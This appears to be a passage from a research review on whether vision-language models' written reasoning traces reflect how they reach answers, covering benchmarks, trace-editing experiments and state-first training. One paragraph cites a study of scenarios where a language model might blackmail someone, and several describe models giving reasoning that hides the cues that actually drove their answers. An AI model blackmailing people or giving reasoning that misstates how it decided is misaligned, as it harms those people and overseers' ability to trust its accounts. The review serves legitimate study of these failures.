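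Studies of newer models also find correct answers with wrong explanations, but their rates aren't directly comparable with Bourigault's because the studies use different formats and define failure differently.

In the closest comparison, Lu and colleagues asked 15 VLMs multiple-choice questions about multi-panel scientific figures and requested a brief explanation with each answer. For 251 questions, a judge then checked whether the model's explanation picked the right object, applied the right experimental conditions, connected the object to the right part of the figure, and read the value there correctly. The judge used reference records that people had reviewed.

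The share of correct answers that came with an explicit factual error ranged from 8.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 56.6% for Molmo2-8B. Two models appear in both studies. GPT-4o's rate was 24.8% in Lu and colleagues' study and 31% in Bourigault's table, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's was 20.7% and 33%. Lu and colleagues didn't count omissions as errors, which may partly explain their lower rates. Of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 190 correct answers, 16 contained an explicit error and another eight lacked some of the necessary support.

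In this study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5.4 mini (72.1% against 71.3%), but GPT-5.4 mini led by five points when the supporting facts also had to be correct.

Strong models can give a correct answer with a false step in the explanation even when there is no image to misread. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard physics questions without images. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. Two of these three models are the best performers in Bourigault's table, where their rates were 24% and 18%. The physics questions were much harder than Bourigault's, so the similar rates may be a coincidence.

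*GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a small result for GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5, from a competition in which a system has to answer a question and choose the view that supports the answer. GPT-5.6 answered 54 of the 59 questions correctly (91.5%), but got both the answer and the view right on only 42 (71.2%), so 12 of its 54 correct answers (22%) came with the wrong view. With so few questions, the true rate could easily be 11 points higher or lower. Choosing a view is also a much coarser test than filling in a trace, because a model can choose the right view and misdescribe what it shows.

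The failure rate depends heavily on the questions. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) measured how often models contradict themselves when they reason about visual differences. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 5.0% of cases when the differing area was large and in 22.8% when it was small. The rate for Claude 4.5 Haiku rose from 16.5% to 37.5%. A test-maker could therefore more than quadruple GPT-4o's rate just by choosing images with smaller differences. Bourigault's 18% for Opus likewise applies to these diagrams and doesn't predict how often its traces would fail on other images.

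### Which step fails?

Bourigault concludes that most models fail mainly at the transition, where they predict how the scene will change, rather than at describing the initial scene. The main table gives some support for this, since all seven models got more initial states right than transitions. The floors show the same pattern among hidden inconsistencies. GPT-4o's floor of 22.2% consists entirely of correct answers with a wrong transition, and its total rate is 31%, so at least 72% of its hidden inconsistencies include a wrong transition. Opus has the lowest proportion, at least 58%. However, a wrong transition may begin with a misread scene. A model that misreads a force as pointing left will probably predict movement to the left.

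A breakdown of the failed traces by error label is harder to interpret. Transition errors are the largest category, at 28%, followed by state errors at 22%, relation errors at 15% and force errors at 12%. But relations and forces are part of the initial state, so errors in describing the scene account for 49% in total. The verifier also checks the initial state first and counts each trace only under the first check it fails. A trace with both kinds of error therefore counts as a scene error, which makes transition errors look rarer than they are. The breakdown covers 1,740 failed traces, more than the 1,508 that seven models would produce by answering their questions once each, so it must include traces from additional runs.

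#### Replacing a field with the correct one

A more direct way to find the weak step is to give the model the correct version of a step and see whether its answers improve. Bourigault put the gold initial state into the prompt and asked the model for the answer. The visual-state gap is the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points. A large positive gap means the model would answer more questions correctly if it could read the scene. The transition gap is the corresponding change from supplying the gold transition.

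| Model | Visual-state gap | Transition gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −9 | −13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −7 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | +19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +8 | +20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +16 | +30 |

A correct transition made a large difference for GPT-4o, while a correct description of the scene made almost none. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained from both, but nearly twice as much from the transition. Bourigault takes these results as the main evidence that the transition is the bottleneck.

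The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a gold transition gives away more of the answer than a gold state does. For the block on the slope, the gold state gives the angle, the mass and the forces, but the model still has to work out what follows. The gold transition gives the formula a = g sin θ, which leaves one multiplication. If the question asks which way something will move, the transition's `effect` entry may be the answer. Even a model that was equally bad at both steps would probably show a larger transition gap.

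The negative gaps are stranger, because Opus got fewer answers right when Bourigault gave it correct information. It lost 13 points when that information was the correct transition. Bourigault suggests that the two strongest models have learned to make up for mistakes in reading a scene by checking for internal consistency, and that a gold state in an unfamiliar format disrupts this. Bourigault also advises caution in interpreting such tests for strong models.

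No experiment in the paper tests this explanation, and it concerns the models' internal computation, which Bourigault elsewhere claims no insight into. At least two simpler explanations are possible. The ordinary prompt makes the model write out a full trace before answering, whereas the prompts with gold fields ask it to determine the answer from the information provided. Opus may have lost accuracy because it no longer wrote down its reasoning. In a separate test, it did far worse when Bourigault asked for the answer alone. The gold fields may also be incomplete, especially for the converted questions, and a strong model that relies on an incomplete description could do worse than if it read the image itself.

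Two experiments could help separate these explanations. If missing reasoning caused the loss, the loss should disappear when Opus is given the gold state but must still write a full trace. Giving Opus its own initial state back, in the same format as the gold one, would test whether the unfamiliar format causes the loss. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since with 194 questions a gap of one or two points is well within sampling error and a gap of nine points is close to the limit.

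#### Models that see correctly and still predict wrongly

*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two steps separately without giving the model any answers. Its benchmark, WM-ABench, uses images from six simulators. Some questions test perception, for example by asking which object is larger or which way something is moving. Others test prediction by asking which state will follow an event or an action. To make guessing harder, many of the wrong options show what would have happened after a different action or from a different starting state.

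Qwen2-VL, the best model in Gao and colleagues' main comparison, averaged 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. To test whether the prediction errors began as perception errors, they looked at predictions only for scenes where all the models had answered every relevant perception question correctly. If misperception were the main cause of the wrong predictions, prediction accuracy should have risen sharply.

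The change was small for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5, ranging from −1.1 to +4.0 points across collisions, slides and drops. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the physical knowledge needed to simulate how objects interact. This finding agrees with Bourigault's result for GPT-4o, and it avoids the problem with the gold transition because the models received no extra information.

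Any knowledge the models had transferred poorly between settings. Qwen2-VL correctly predicted the outcome of dropping an object 95.3% of the time in one simulator and 59.2% in another, although objects fall for the same reason in both. Newer models did better on some of these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and other leading models of early 2025 scored 60–79% on collisions and slides in one of the simulators, compared with 47–60% for the earlier models.

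However, the perception questions are fairly easy to pass. A model can correctly identify a box as red, large and near the edge of a table without representing its position precisely enough to predict whether the box will fall.

#### When the physics is easy and the measurement is hard

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies that kind of precision, mainly in models that generate video, but it also tests VLMs on the same images. In one task, a box sticks out over the edge of a desk and falls if more than half of it is past the edge. The researchers moved the box in small steps through this tipping point, did the same with a block on a slope, a seesaw and a stack of blocks, and asked the models to predict what would happen in each of 480 images.

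Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a much newer model than any in Bourigault's table, was right 74.2% of the time when it answered directly from the image. On the images closest to the tipping point, its accuracy was 38%, because it tended to predict the event too early. Accuracy did not pass 90% until eleven steps away from the tipping point.

Luo and colleagues then let the same model write and run code to measure distances in the image before answering. It made three mistakes across the 480 images. In a further version, the model also rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator and used the simulation to decide. Running the simulation changed 4 of 761 predictions. The model could already predict what would happen to a box in a given position, and its errors came from misjudging the position.

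This is the opposite of Bourigault's result for GPT-4o, and the tasks explain at least part of the difference. Whether a box tips depends on one quantity and a simple rule, while a collision or circuit problem can require several steps of calculation. The models are also several generations apart, and a newer model may have learned introductory mechanics but still be unable to judge a few millimetres from an image.

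Lu and colleagues also found that all 15 of their models made explicit errors most often in reading the value itself, ahead of errors about the object, the conditions or the connection between panels. A model can misread a figure because it looks in the wrong place, so on 57 questions they told Qwen3.5-35B-A3B which object and conditions to look for, without revealing the value. Correct readings rose from 29 to 42, and the share of correct answers rose by 14 percentage points. Giving the model enlarged sections of the figure instead raised correct readings only from 29 to 30. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, did best with both kinds of help.

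These hints resemble a gold initial state, and they helped this model much more than Bourigault's gold states helped GPT-4o. A model has more chances to pick the wrong object in a figure with many panels than in a diagram with one block and one slope.

The box on the desk is difficult for a state-transition trace because the relation "box on desk" is true both just before and just after the tipping point. A model can therefore fill in `objects` and `relations` correctly and still leave out the overhang, which decides the outcome. The trace can expose the error only if `variables` includes the overhang as a number and a gold state supplies the true value.

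## Does a trace that agrees with the answer show how the model reached it?

In Bourigault's tests, the final answer matched the trace between 72% and 91% of the time, depending on the model. Those figures don't measure how often the answer came from the written reasoning, and the proof by Foutter and colleagues about driving models helps explain why.

### When the answer can only come through the text

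The driving models in question take in camera images *o*, write three pieces of text and then output a path *a* for the car. The first text, z₁, describes the scene. The second, z₂, justifies a manoeuvre, and z₃ names the manoeuvre in fixed terms such as "yield" or "turn right". For any model that writes in this order, the probability of a complete output is

π(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = π(z₁ | o) · π(z₂ | z₁, o) · π(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) · π(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

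The images appear in every factor. The model can go back to the picture at each step, and nothing forces the path to depend on the text. Foutter and colleagues call a model faithful if its probabilities reduce to a simple chain:

π(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Now each step depends only on the one before it. If someone changes z₃ from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, because the images can affect the path only through z₃.

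They then pick five pairs that should agree: the images with z₁, z₁ with z₂, z₂ with z₃, z₃ with the path, and z₂ with the path. Each pair scores 1 if its members agree in meaning and 0 otherwise, and the trace's score is the product of the five. In the proof, the later member of each neighbouring pair in the chain comes from the earlier one alone, so its content must fit. The justification z₂ and the path aren't neighbours, but z₂ can affect the path only through z₃, so the path must fit z₂ as well. Given a perfect judge of agreement, every trace from a faithful model therefore scores 1, and a single 0 shows that the model isn't faithful in this sense.

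A state-transition trace also has three fields between the image and the answer, so the five pairs carry over.

| Driving model | State-transition trace | Example for the block on the slope | Bourigault's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and z₁ | Image and s₀ | The diagram and `state_0` both have 30° | Only through a gold state |
| z₁ and z₂ | s₀ and Δs | The forces listed would push the block the way `transition` has it moving | Compare direction words |
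| z₂ and z₃ | Δs and s₁ | A downhill acceleration goes with a gain in downhill speed | Compare direction words |
| z₃ and path | s₁ and answer | Both have 4.9 m/s² | Flag a ratio above 100 or below 0.01 |
| z₂ and path | Δs and answer | The answer is what g sin θ gives | None |

The slope trace doesn't perfectly fit a strict chain, in which `state_1` could depend only on the transition. Here `transition` contains the formula a = g sin θ and `state_0` contains the angle, so the model needs both fields to work out `state_1`. Checking fields two at a time can therefore miss an error. An acceleration of 8.5 m/s² is consistent with the formula alone and with an angle of 30° alone, but not with the two together.

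The proof also moves from "depends only on" to "agrees with", which doesn't always follow. If a model always steers left when it reads "turn right" in its own text, its path depends entirely on the text, but the text and path fail the check. Arithmetic mistakes are a more ordinary example. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down three chart values before its answer. In one experiment, it got all three values right on 245 questions but answered 48 of those questions wrong. It may well have used the values and added them incorrectly. A contradiction shows that the answer didn't follow from the trace as a reader would expect, but not whether the model bypassed the trace or used it and made a mistake.

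### How a consistent trace can mislead

A model may reach the answer first and then write the other fields to match it, as in the earlier case of a recalled textbook problem. Putting `answer` last in the JSON doesn't rule this out, because the model can already have the answer before it writes the first key.

The trace and the answer may also agree because both come from the same misreading. If a model takes a 30° slope for a 60° one, it will write 60° in `state_0` and may separately arrive at 8.5 m/s² from the picture. A model that misreads the angle and then works out the answer from its trace produces the same text. In that case, the trace does show how the model reached its answer, even though it describes the scene incorrectly.

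Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes by writing two object counts and then an answer based on them. On 33,723 test questions, the answer followed from the stated counts 100.0% of the time, but in 2,072 cases at least one count was wrong. The answer was also wrong in 1,555 of those cases and right in the other 517. A check that compared only the counts with the answer would have missed essentially all 2,072 misreadings.

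Agreement is also weaker evidence that the model relied on the trace when the model is good at the task. Suppose a model gets `state_1` right 90% of the time and, by a separate route, gets the answer right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two will agree at least 81% of the time because both are usually right. If the model instead always copied its answer correctly from the trace, they would agree 100% of the time. Seeing them agree on one question therefore multiplies the odds of reliance by at most 1/0.81, or about 1.23, which would raise a 50% probability of reliance to about 55%.

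A language model can easily make one sentence agree with the next, but a driving model must also turn its text into a path. Before any reinforcement learning, the planner that Foutter and colleagues built passed all five checks on only 27.7% of about 20,000 German driving scenes, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Its written justification matched the manoeuvre it named 95.1% of the time, but that manoeuvre matched the path only 60.1% of the time. The answer in a state-transition trace is text, like the rest of the trace, so a high rate of agreement between the two parts is less impressive than it would be between text and a steering path.

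### Changing the text and watching the answer

To find out whether a model relies on a piece of text, researchers change the text and observe the effect. Two 2023 studies of text-only models set the pattern. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted cues in the prompt that pushed a model towards a particular answer, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always A. The models often followed the cue and wrote reasoning that justified the answer without mentioning it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues instead changed the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and checked whether the final answer changed. The effect varied widely from task to task.

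*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies Turpin and colleagues' approach to images. The researchers removed an object from a picture and, when this substantially changed the probabilities of the model's answers, checked whether the model's explanation had mentioned the object. Across eight open VLMs, explanations written after the answer mentioned the object more consistently than reasoning written before it. An explanation written afterwards can't have produced the answer, so a model's text can mention the right evidence even if the model didn't rely on that text to reach its answer.

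Bourigault's test resembles the approach of Lanham and colleagues. It edits one physical variable in a gold trace, such as the direction of a force, and measures how often the model's answer changes. For the closed models, the answer changed 84.1% of the time on average. Bourigault concludes that the models are sensitive to the content of a trace.

That conclusion is fair but narrow. The test uses the gold trace, which the model reads as part of its instructions. A model can follow a trace it is given and still not use the traces it writes itself. The rate also counts any change of answer, even if the edited trace implies a different answer from the new one. The ideal rate is below 100%, because some edits should not change the answer. For example, doubling the mass of the block on a frictionless slope should leave the acceleration at 4.9 m/s². The test also has no control for wording, so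 some answers might have changed if Bourigault had only rephrased the trace.

Wang and colleagues gave two models a chart, a question and a written list of the values needed to answer it. With the correct values, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 85.4% of the questions correctly and Molmo2-O-7B answered 92.1%. With false values that contradicted the chart and implied a different answer, accuracy fell to 45.7% and 38.4%, although the models still had the chart.

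So the models often followed the false text. But Qwen still gave the answer that matched the chart on 45.7% of the questions, so it followed the false values at most 54.3% of the time. For Molmo the maximum is 53.7%, which leaves out the 7.9% of its outputs that were invalid. These maximums assume that every valid wrong answer was the one the false values implied. Text and image both influenced the answers, and neither fully determined them. As in Bourigault's test, though, the experimenter supplied the text.

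### Editing the model's own trace

A more conclusive test, which no one seems to have run on state-transition traces, is to let a VLM write `state_0` for an image, stop it, change one value and let it continue from there. If the slope's angle is changed from 30° to 45°, as in the earlier example, the acceleration should be 6.9 m/s².

| `state_1` after the edit | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
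| 6.9 | 6.9 | The later fields follow from the edited one |
| 6.9 | 4.9 | The model bypasses the trace at the last step |
| 4.9 | 4.9 | The model works from the image or from memory, not from the stated angle |
| The model corrects the angle to 30°, then writes 4.9 | 4.9 | The model noticed a conflict with the image |

Editing `state_1` instead would test only the last step, from `state_1` to the answer. The experimenter needs to be able to insert text into an unfinished output, which most closed models don't allow but the three open models in Bourigault's study do.

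Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied two VLMs, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. Inserting mistakes into the written part of a model's reasoning changed its accuracy a lot, but replacing the zoomed-in crops with crops of the wrong area hardly changed it. The models therefore depended far more on their written reasoning than on the visual evidence that was supposed to support it. But the reasoning was free-form, and the study measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether a changed answer was the one the altered text implied. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) describes a related test, which removes one unit of a correct trace at a time and counts how often the VLM's answer becomes wrong.

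The closest experiment on structured traces tests text-only models. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where an intermediate structure determines the answer, so every edit to that structure has one correct consequence. One of their four tasks closely resembles a state-transition trace. The model reads a short Python function, writes out the variables' values step by step and predicts the output. The researchers then changed one value in the model's own record, gave it the edited record and asked for the output again.

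The output of Qwen3-235B, the largest of the 12 models tested, matched its own record 74% of the time, but matched both the original record and the edited one only 16% of the time. For the smaller Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 60% and 43%. On three of the four tasks, the average drop across all the models was about 18 to 23 percentage points. Looking only at the unedited records would have overstated how much the models relied on them, especially for the model whose outputs matched those records most often.

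Some of the drop came from difficulty with the calculation. When Somov and colleagues had the model pass its record to a program that worked out the answer, most of the gaps shrank to less than three points. They argue that on the Python task the stronger models had been ignoring the record and computing the output directly from the function, since the gap closed once they had to pass the record on. Instructions helped much less, and telling Qwen3-8B to treat the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" left its score on the Python task unchanged at 30%. All the models were older, and any built-in reasoning was turned off, so current models may behave differently.

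Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited what driving models had written before they produced a path. An edit might change "nudge left" to "nudge right", or replace the decision with one from another scene. To separate meaning from wording, they also paraphrased the same reasoning and subtracted the effect:

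effect of the edit = (shift in the path after the edit) − (shift in the path after a paraphrase)

Across four models, changing the text's meaning moved the path much less than blanking out the cameras did. Losing the cameras is a drastic change, so almost any other effect would look small in comparison. Weak dependence on the text is also unsurprising for one model, ORION, because its planner reads an internal signal instead. A test of state-transition traces should still copy the paraphrase control.

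Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) give less direct evidence for the same conclusion in *CausalDriveBench*. The models that most accurately answered questions about cause and effect in a driving scene did not predict the best paths when the scene changed. A comparison between models can't show what happens inside any one of them, but it shows that good answers about causes don't guarantee good path predictions.

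### Why an ignored edit is hard to interpret

If a VLM still answers 4.9 m/s² after someone changes the angle in its trace to 45°, it may be ignoring the trace. It may also be right to do so, because the diagram still shows a 30° slope. The same problem arises in text-only tasks whenever the original question is still in view, as the Python function was in Somov and colleagues' study.

One way around this is to edit something that the image can't contradict. The `assumptions` list is ideal. If a diagram doesn't specify friction and the model has written "no friction", the experimenter can change this to a friction coefficient of 0.2. The answer should then fall to about 3.2 m/s².

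Artificial edits can also understate how much a model relies on its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared handwritten edits with replacement sentences the model generated, in scenarios where a language model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The handwritten edits had almost no effect. The model's own replacements changed its behaviour much more, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or the reporting. Inserted sentences often didn't fit their surroundings, and the model ignored or quickly overwrote them. A careful test of state-transition traces would therefore also have the model write `state_0` many times, select the versions that contain a different angle, and check whether its answers changed with the angle.

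### Do models follow the rules they state?

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested reliance without editing anything. They asked five VLMs to state a rule for what percentage of an object's pixels must be red for the object to count as red. They then showed the models line drawings with between 0% and 100% of the area coloured in and asked what colour the object was. The rule plays the role of the `transition` field, the coloured percentage that of `state_0` and the colour name that of the answer. No colour name is objectively correct for a half-red apple, so the test measures only whether the model follows its own rule.

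GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a familiar colour. This seems to be the rate at the worst levels of colouring, because the models almost always followed their rules at the extremes. When asked to estimate the percentage of coloured pixels, GPT-5-mini came close to the true value, so poor perception doesn't explain the violations. With the amount of visible ink and colour held equal, the models followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points less often for objects in their usual colour than for plain shapes. Knowledge of usual colours, such as that apples are red, apparently influenced the answers independently of the stated rule.

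The rule also depended on the image. As the coloured share rose from 0% to 100%, Qwen3.5-9B's stated threshold for familiar objects rose from 30% to over 60%. This drift disappeared when the models generated their rule before receiving an image.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed in both ways on a drawing of an apple that was 10% red. In one version of the test, it saw the apple, set a threshold of 30% for calling it red, estimated that 15–25% of the pixels were red, described the apple as mostly white and then called it red. A trace checker could catch this contradiction. In another version, where the model named the colour before stating its rule, it answered "white" and then gave a threshold of 75%, which it presented as an industry standard. This rule agrees with the answer but can't have produced it, because the answer came first.

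The evidence that people follow their own rules is mixed, although Nemitz and colleagues, who also tested 173 people, describe them as faithful. People who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings chose 60% on average, but they began to use the colour name when about 33% of the drawing was coloured. The researchers attribute the gap to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured, but the errors they cite are only 10–20%, which doesn't seem enough to explain all of it. Consistency was above 80% when measured against thresholds that the researchers derived from people's actual choices, but deriving the thresholds that way partly guarantees high consistency. The clearer difference from the models is that people treated apples and plain shapes alike.

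### Does an audit need to know the cause?

Bourigault's reply to such worries is that the audit isn't meant to identify causes. A trace publicly commits the model to a description of the scene. If that description has a net force to the right and an acceleration to the left, it is wrong whether or not the model used it.

This is a good reply when a person or program uses the stated scene itself, such as a student reading a tutor's explanation or a planning program reading `state_0`. The stated scene does cause what the planner does next, because the planner reads nothing else. The reply is also enough for a benchmark designed to measure only how often models give coherent accounts.

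A trace that agrees with the answer isn't enough for someone who wants to predict or control the model. A correct trace for a 30° slope is evidence that the model can handle a 37° slope only if the model worked through those steps to reach its answer. A model that remembered the textbook answer could write the same trace and fail on the new angle. Correcting a trace also doesn't help if the correction has no effect on the answer. Somov and colleagues give the example of a doctor who fixes an entry in a model's diagnostic checklist and expects the diagnosis to change. In their experiments, models were generally less likely to follow an edit that repaired an error than one that introduced an error. A trace without errors can also leave out something that influenced the answer, such as the planted cues of 2023.

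The reply also doesn't cover Bourigault's use of the traces to decide how to improve a model. Bourigault recommends better grounding for models whose traces mostly contain errors about the scene, and better dynamics for models whose traces mostly fail at the transition. That advice assumes that the faulty field shows where the model's reasoning went wrong. If the model wrote the fields to fit an answer it already had, improving its account of transitions might improve its explanations without changing its answers.

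A designer can avoid part of the problem by having a program recompute the acceleration from the trace and report that result, discarding whatever the model wrote under `answer`. The reported answer would then depend on the trace by construction, much as it did when Somov and colleagues used a tool for the calculation. This doesn't guarantee that the trace came from the image. A model that had already reached an answer could still write an angle that produces it, and only comparing `state_0` with the image would reveal that.

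## Does writing the state before the answer help the model answer?

Even if a trace doesn't show how a model reached its answer, writing the state first might improve the answer, because a VLM can draw on text it has already written. Wang and colleagues measured how much difference this makes on questions about charts and simple scenes.

They have the model write what they call a task state, which contains just the facts from the image that are enough to answer the question. If someone asks for the sum of two bars in a chart, the task state is the two values, in the order in which the question mentions them. It resembles Bourigault's `state_0`, but nothing corresponds to the transition or the resulting state. The answer y follows from the question q and the task state z by a fixed rule:

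y = φ(q, z)

Here φ is a comparison, a subtraction or an addition. The task state is "exactly scorable", meaning a program can compare it with the correct values without interpreting any prose. The correct values come from the data tables behind the charts in ChartQA, a collection of real charts, and from the object lists behind the computer-generated scenes in CLEVR. The scoring allows no tolerance, so a model that reads 36.9 where the table has 37 gets the state wrong.

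### Reading and solving, but not together

Wang and colleagues gave the same model the same question in three ways:

| Test | What the model receives | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Image and question | Task state |
| Solve | Question and correct task state, without the image | Answer |
| Direct | Image and question | Answer |

A composition failure is a question on which the model can read the facts (Extract) and work out the answer from them (Solve), but gets the original question wrong (Direct). The table has the results for four small open VLMs on 1,077 chart questions, and for two of them on 33,723 questions about CLEVR scenes.

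| Images | Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Composition failures, as a share of Direct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 40.2% |
| ChartQA | Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| ChartQA | InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 75.6% |
| ChartQA | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2% | 98.1% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 94.5% | 37.5% | 46.1% |
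| CLEVR | Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9% | 99.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% |

InternVL passed both Extract and Solve on 948 of the chart questions, or 88%. If it could combine the two skills reliably, its Direct score should have been about 88% too, but its Direct answers were wrong on 272 of those 948 questions.

Molmo's 17.7% on CLEVR is low because it rarely reported the two counts correctly, so few of its errors could qualify as composition failures. On the questions where it did pass both tests, it failed Direct 57.7% of the time. Molmo also answered more CLEVR questions correctly than it reported correct counts for, so at least a third of its correct answers were to questions on which it reported wrong counts. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since a comparison has only three possible answers.

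Rewording the prompts made little difference. With two other wordings, Molmo failed 30–35% of the chart questions on which it had passed both tests, and MiniCPM failed 28–29%. Including the image doesn't seem to cause these failures either, because models given both the chart and the correct values in the false-state test described earlier did almost as well as on Solve.

However, the Direct prompt tells the model not to explain its reasoning or report any intermediate values. A composition failure is therefore a failure to read and calculate without writing down the intermediate steps. The same model might succeed if it could reason freely, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. They also point out that their method can't determine which facts the model had recovered internally when it failed.

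### Training a model to write the state first

State Realization Tuning, the proposed remedy, fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains the model further on examples of the desired output. Each example has an image, a question and a response that gives the correct task state and then the correct answer. The training adjusts only a small set of weights added to the part of the model that handles language. At test time the model isn't given the state and has to write its own.

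To find out what causes any improvement, the researchers trained three other versions on the same images and questions. The first learned to write only the answer. The second learned to write a fixed, uninformative mark before the answer, to test whether an extra field was enough to help. The third learned to write the same state as in State Realization Tuning, but after the answer.

| Images | Model | Answer only | Fixed mark, then answer | Answer, then state | State, then answer |
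|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.1% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| ChartQA | Molmo2-O-7B | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| ChartQA | InternVL3.5-8B | 87.7% | 86.2% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| ChartQA | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 72.8% | 72.3% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| CLEVR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.7% | 92.9% | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| CLEVR | Molmo2-O-7B | 87.7% | 86.8% | 90.6% | 92.0% |

On the charts, writing the state before the answer removed roughly half of the errors that remained after answer-only training, and neither control removed nearly as many. The comparison between the last two columns is the most informative because those two versions learned from the same facts. Learning to report the values did little for the chart answers unless the model wrote the values before the answer.

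The results on CLEVR are weaker. Each CLEVR figure comes from one training run, while the chart figures are averages over three. For Molmo, the state-first version beat the answer-first version by only 1.4 points. The fixed mark is also an imperfect control because it is shorter than most states, so the model writes less text before answering. A meaningless field of the same length as the state would be a fairer comparison.

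For three of the four models on the charts, answer-only training accounts for more of the improvement than writing the state does. Qwen's score rose from 63.5% to 85.1% with answer-only training, and writing the state first added 6.6 points. The state mattered more for composition failures, the errors it was meant to fix. On the charts, State Realization Tuning corrected 92.5–98.1% of these failures, compared with 58.3–82.4% for answer-only training, and at least 97% of previously correct answers stayed correct.

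Wang and colleagues then tried four harder kinds of question: arithmetic with three chart values, looking up values in a small table, ranking groups of objects by size, and comparing sets of colours. They trained one set of added weights per model on a mixture of all four. The largest gains came on the arithmetic, where Qwen went from 32.3% with answer-only training to 67.7%, and Molmo from 22.7% to 68.7%. Across all four kinds, Qwen rose from 70.2% to 88.8% and Molmo from 50.5% to 81.5%. They didn't repeat the order controls for these questions.

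In all these tasks, once the model has the right state, it needs only a simple calculation to reach the answer. A physics question can require much more work after that, which may be why a correct initial state helped GPT-4o so little in Bourigault's tests.

### Does telling an untrained model to do this work?

Wang and colleagues also gave the four original models an instruction to identify the two relevant values first, use them, and then write only the answer. On the charts this gave lower scores than the ordinary Direct prompt:

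| Model | Direct | Told to find the values first | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 0.1% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 58.0% | 53.4% | 5.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.6% | 11.6% | 78.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 61.6% | 53.9% | 13.6% |

Part of the loss came from formatting. InternVL mostly didn't follow the instruction to write only the answer, and the program marked those outputs wrong. Accepting longer outputs from MiniCPM that ended in a clear answer raised its score to 62.7%, slightly better than Direct. Formatting doesn't explain Qwen's loss, since almost all of its outputs were valid.

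The untrained models were told not to write the state, so this experiment doesn't show whether writing it would help them. In early trials, the researchers asked for both the state and the answer, but they dropped that version because it produced badly formed and overlong outputs.

Splitting the task into two calls gives a better indication. In the first call, the untrained model looks at the chart and writes the two values. In the second, the same model gets the question and those values, without the chart, and writes the answer. This raised accuracy by 12 to 24 points over Direct, to between 75.1% and 90.7%. Three of the four models did better this way than after answer-only training. The split also makes the last step causally faithful, because the second call has no other source for the values.

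### Does the state always belong first?

Other experiments on order have had mixed results. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, asked two VLMs for a JSON object with an answer and a short explanation, and varied which came first. One task was to decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Before fine-tuning, putting the explanation first raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 score on contradictions from 52.1% to 79.2%, but lowered that of the older LLaVA-1.5-7B from 75.6% to 62.4%. It also led to more outputs that a program couldn't parse. After fine-tuning on both orders, both models scored one to five points higher with the answer first on all three kinds of sentence.

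*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition system that picks one of several statements about an image and justifies its choice. Making the model choose before writing the justification cut the error rate of a 7-billion-parameter version from 9.2% to 5.0%. Of the 39 choices that changed, 29 went from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong. The system's designers wanted to keep reasoning about a false statement from influencing the choice.

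The content of the first field may explain these differences. A task state holds the numbers from which the answer follows, and it is the same whichever answer the model then gives. An explanation supports a particular answer, so a model that first writes an explanation for a wrong answer is likely to choose that answer. None of the three studies tests this directly.

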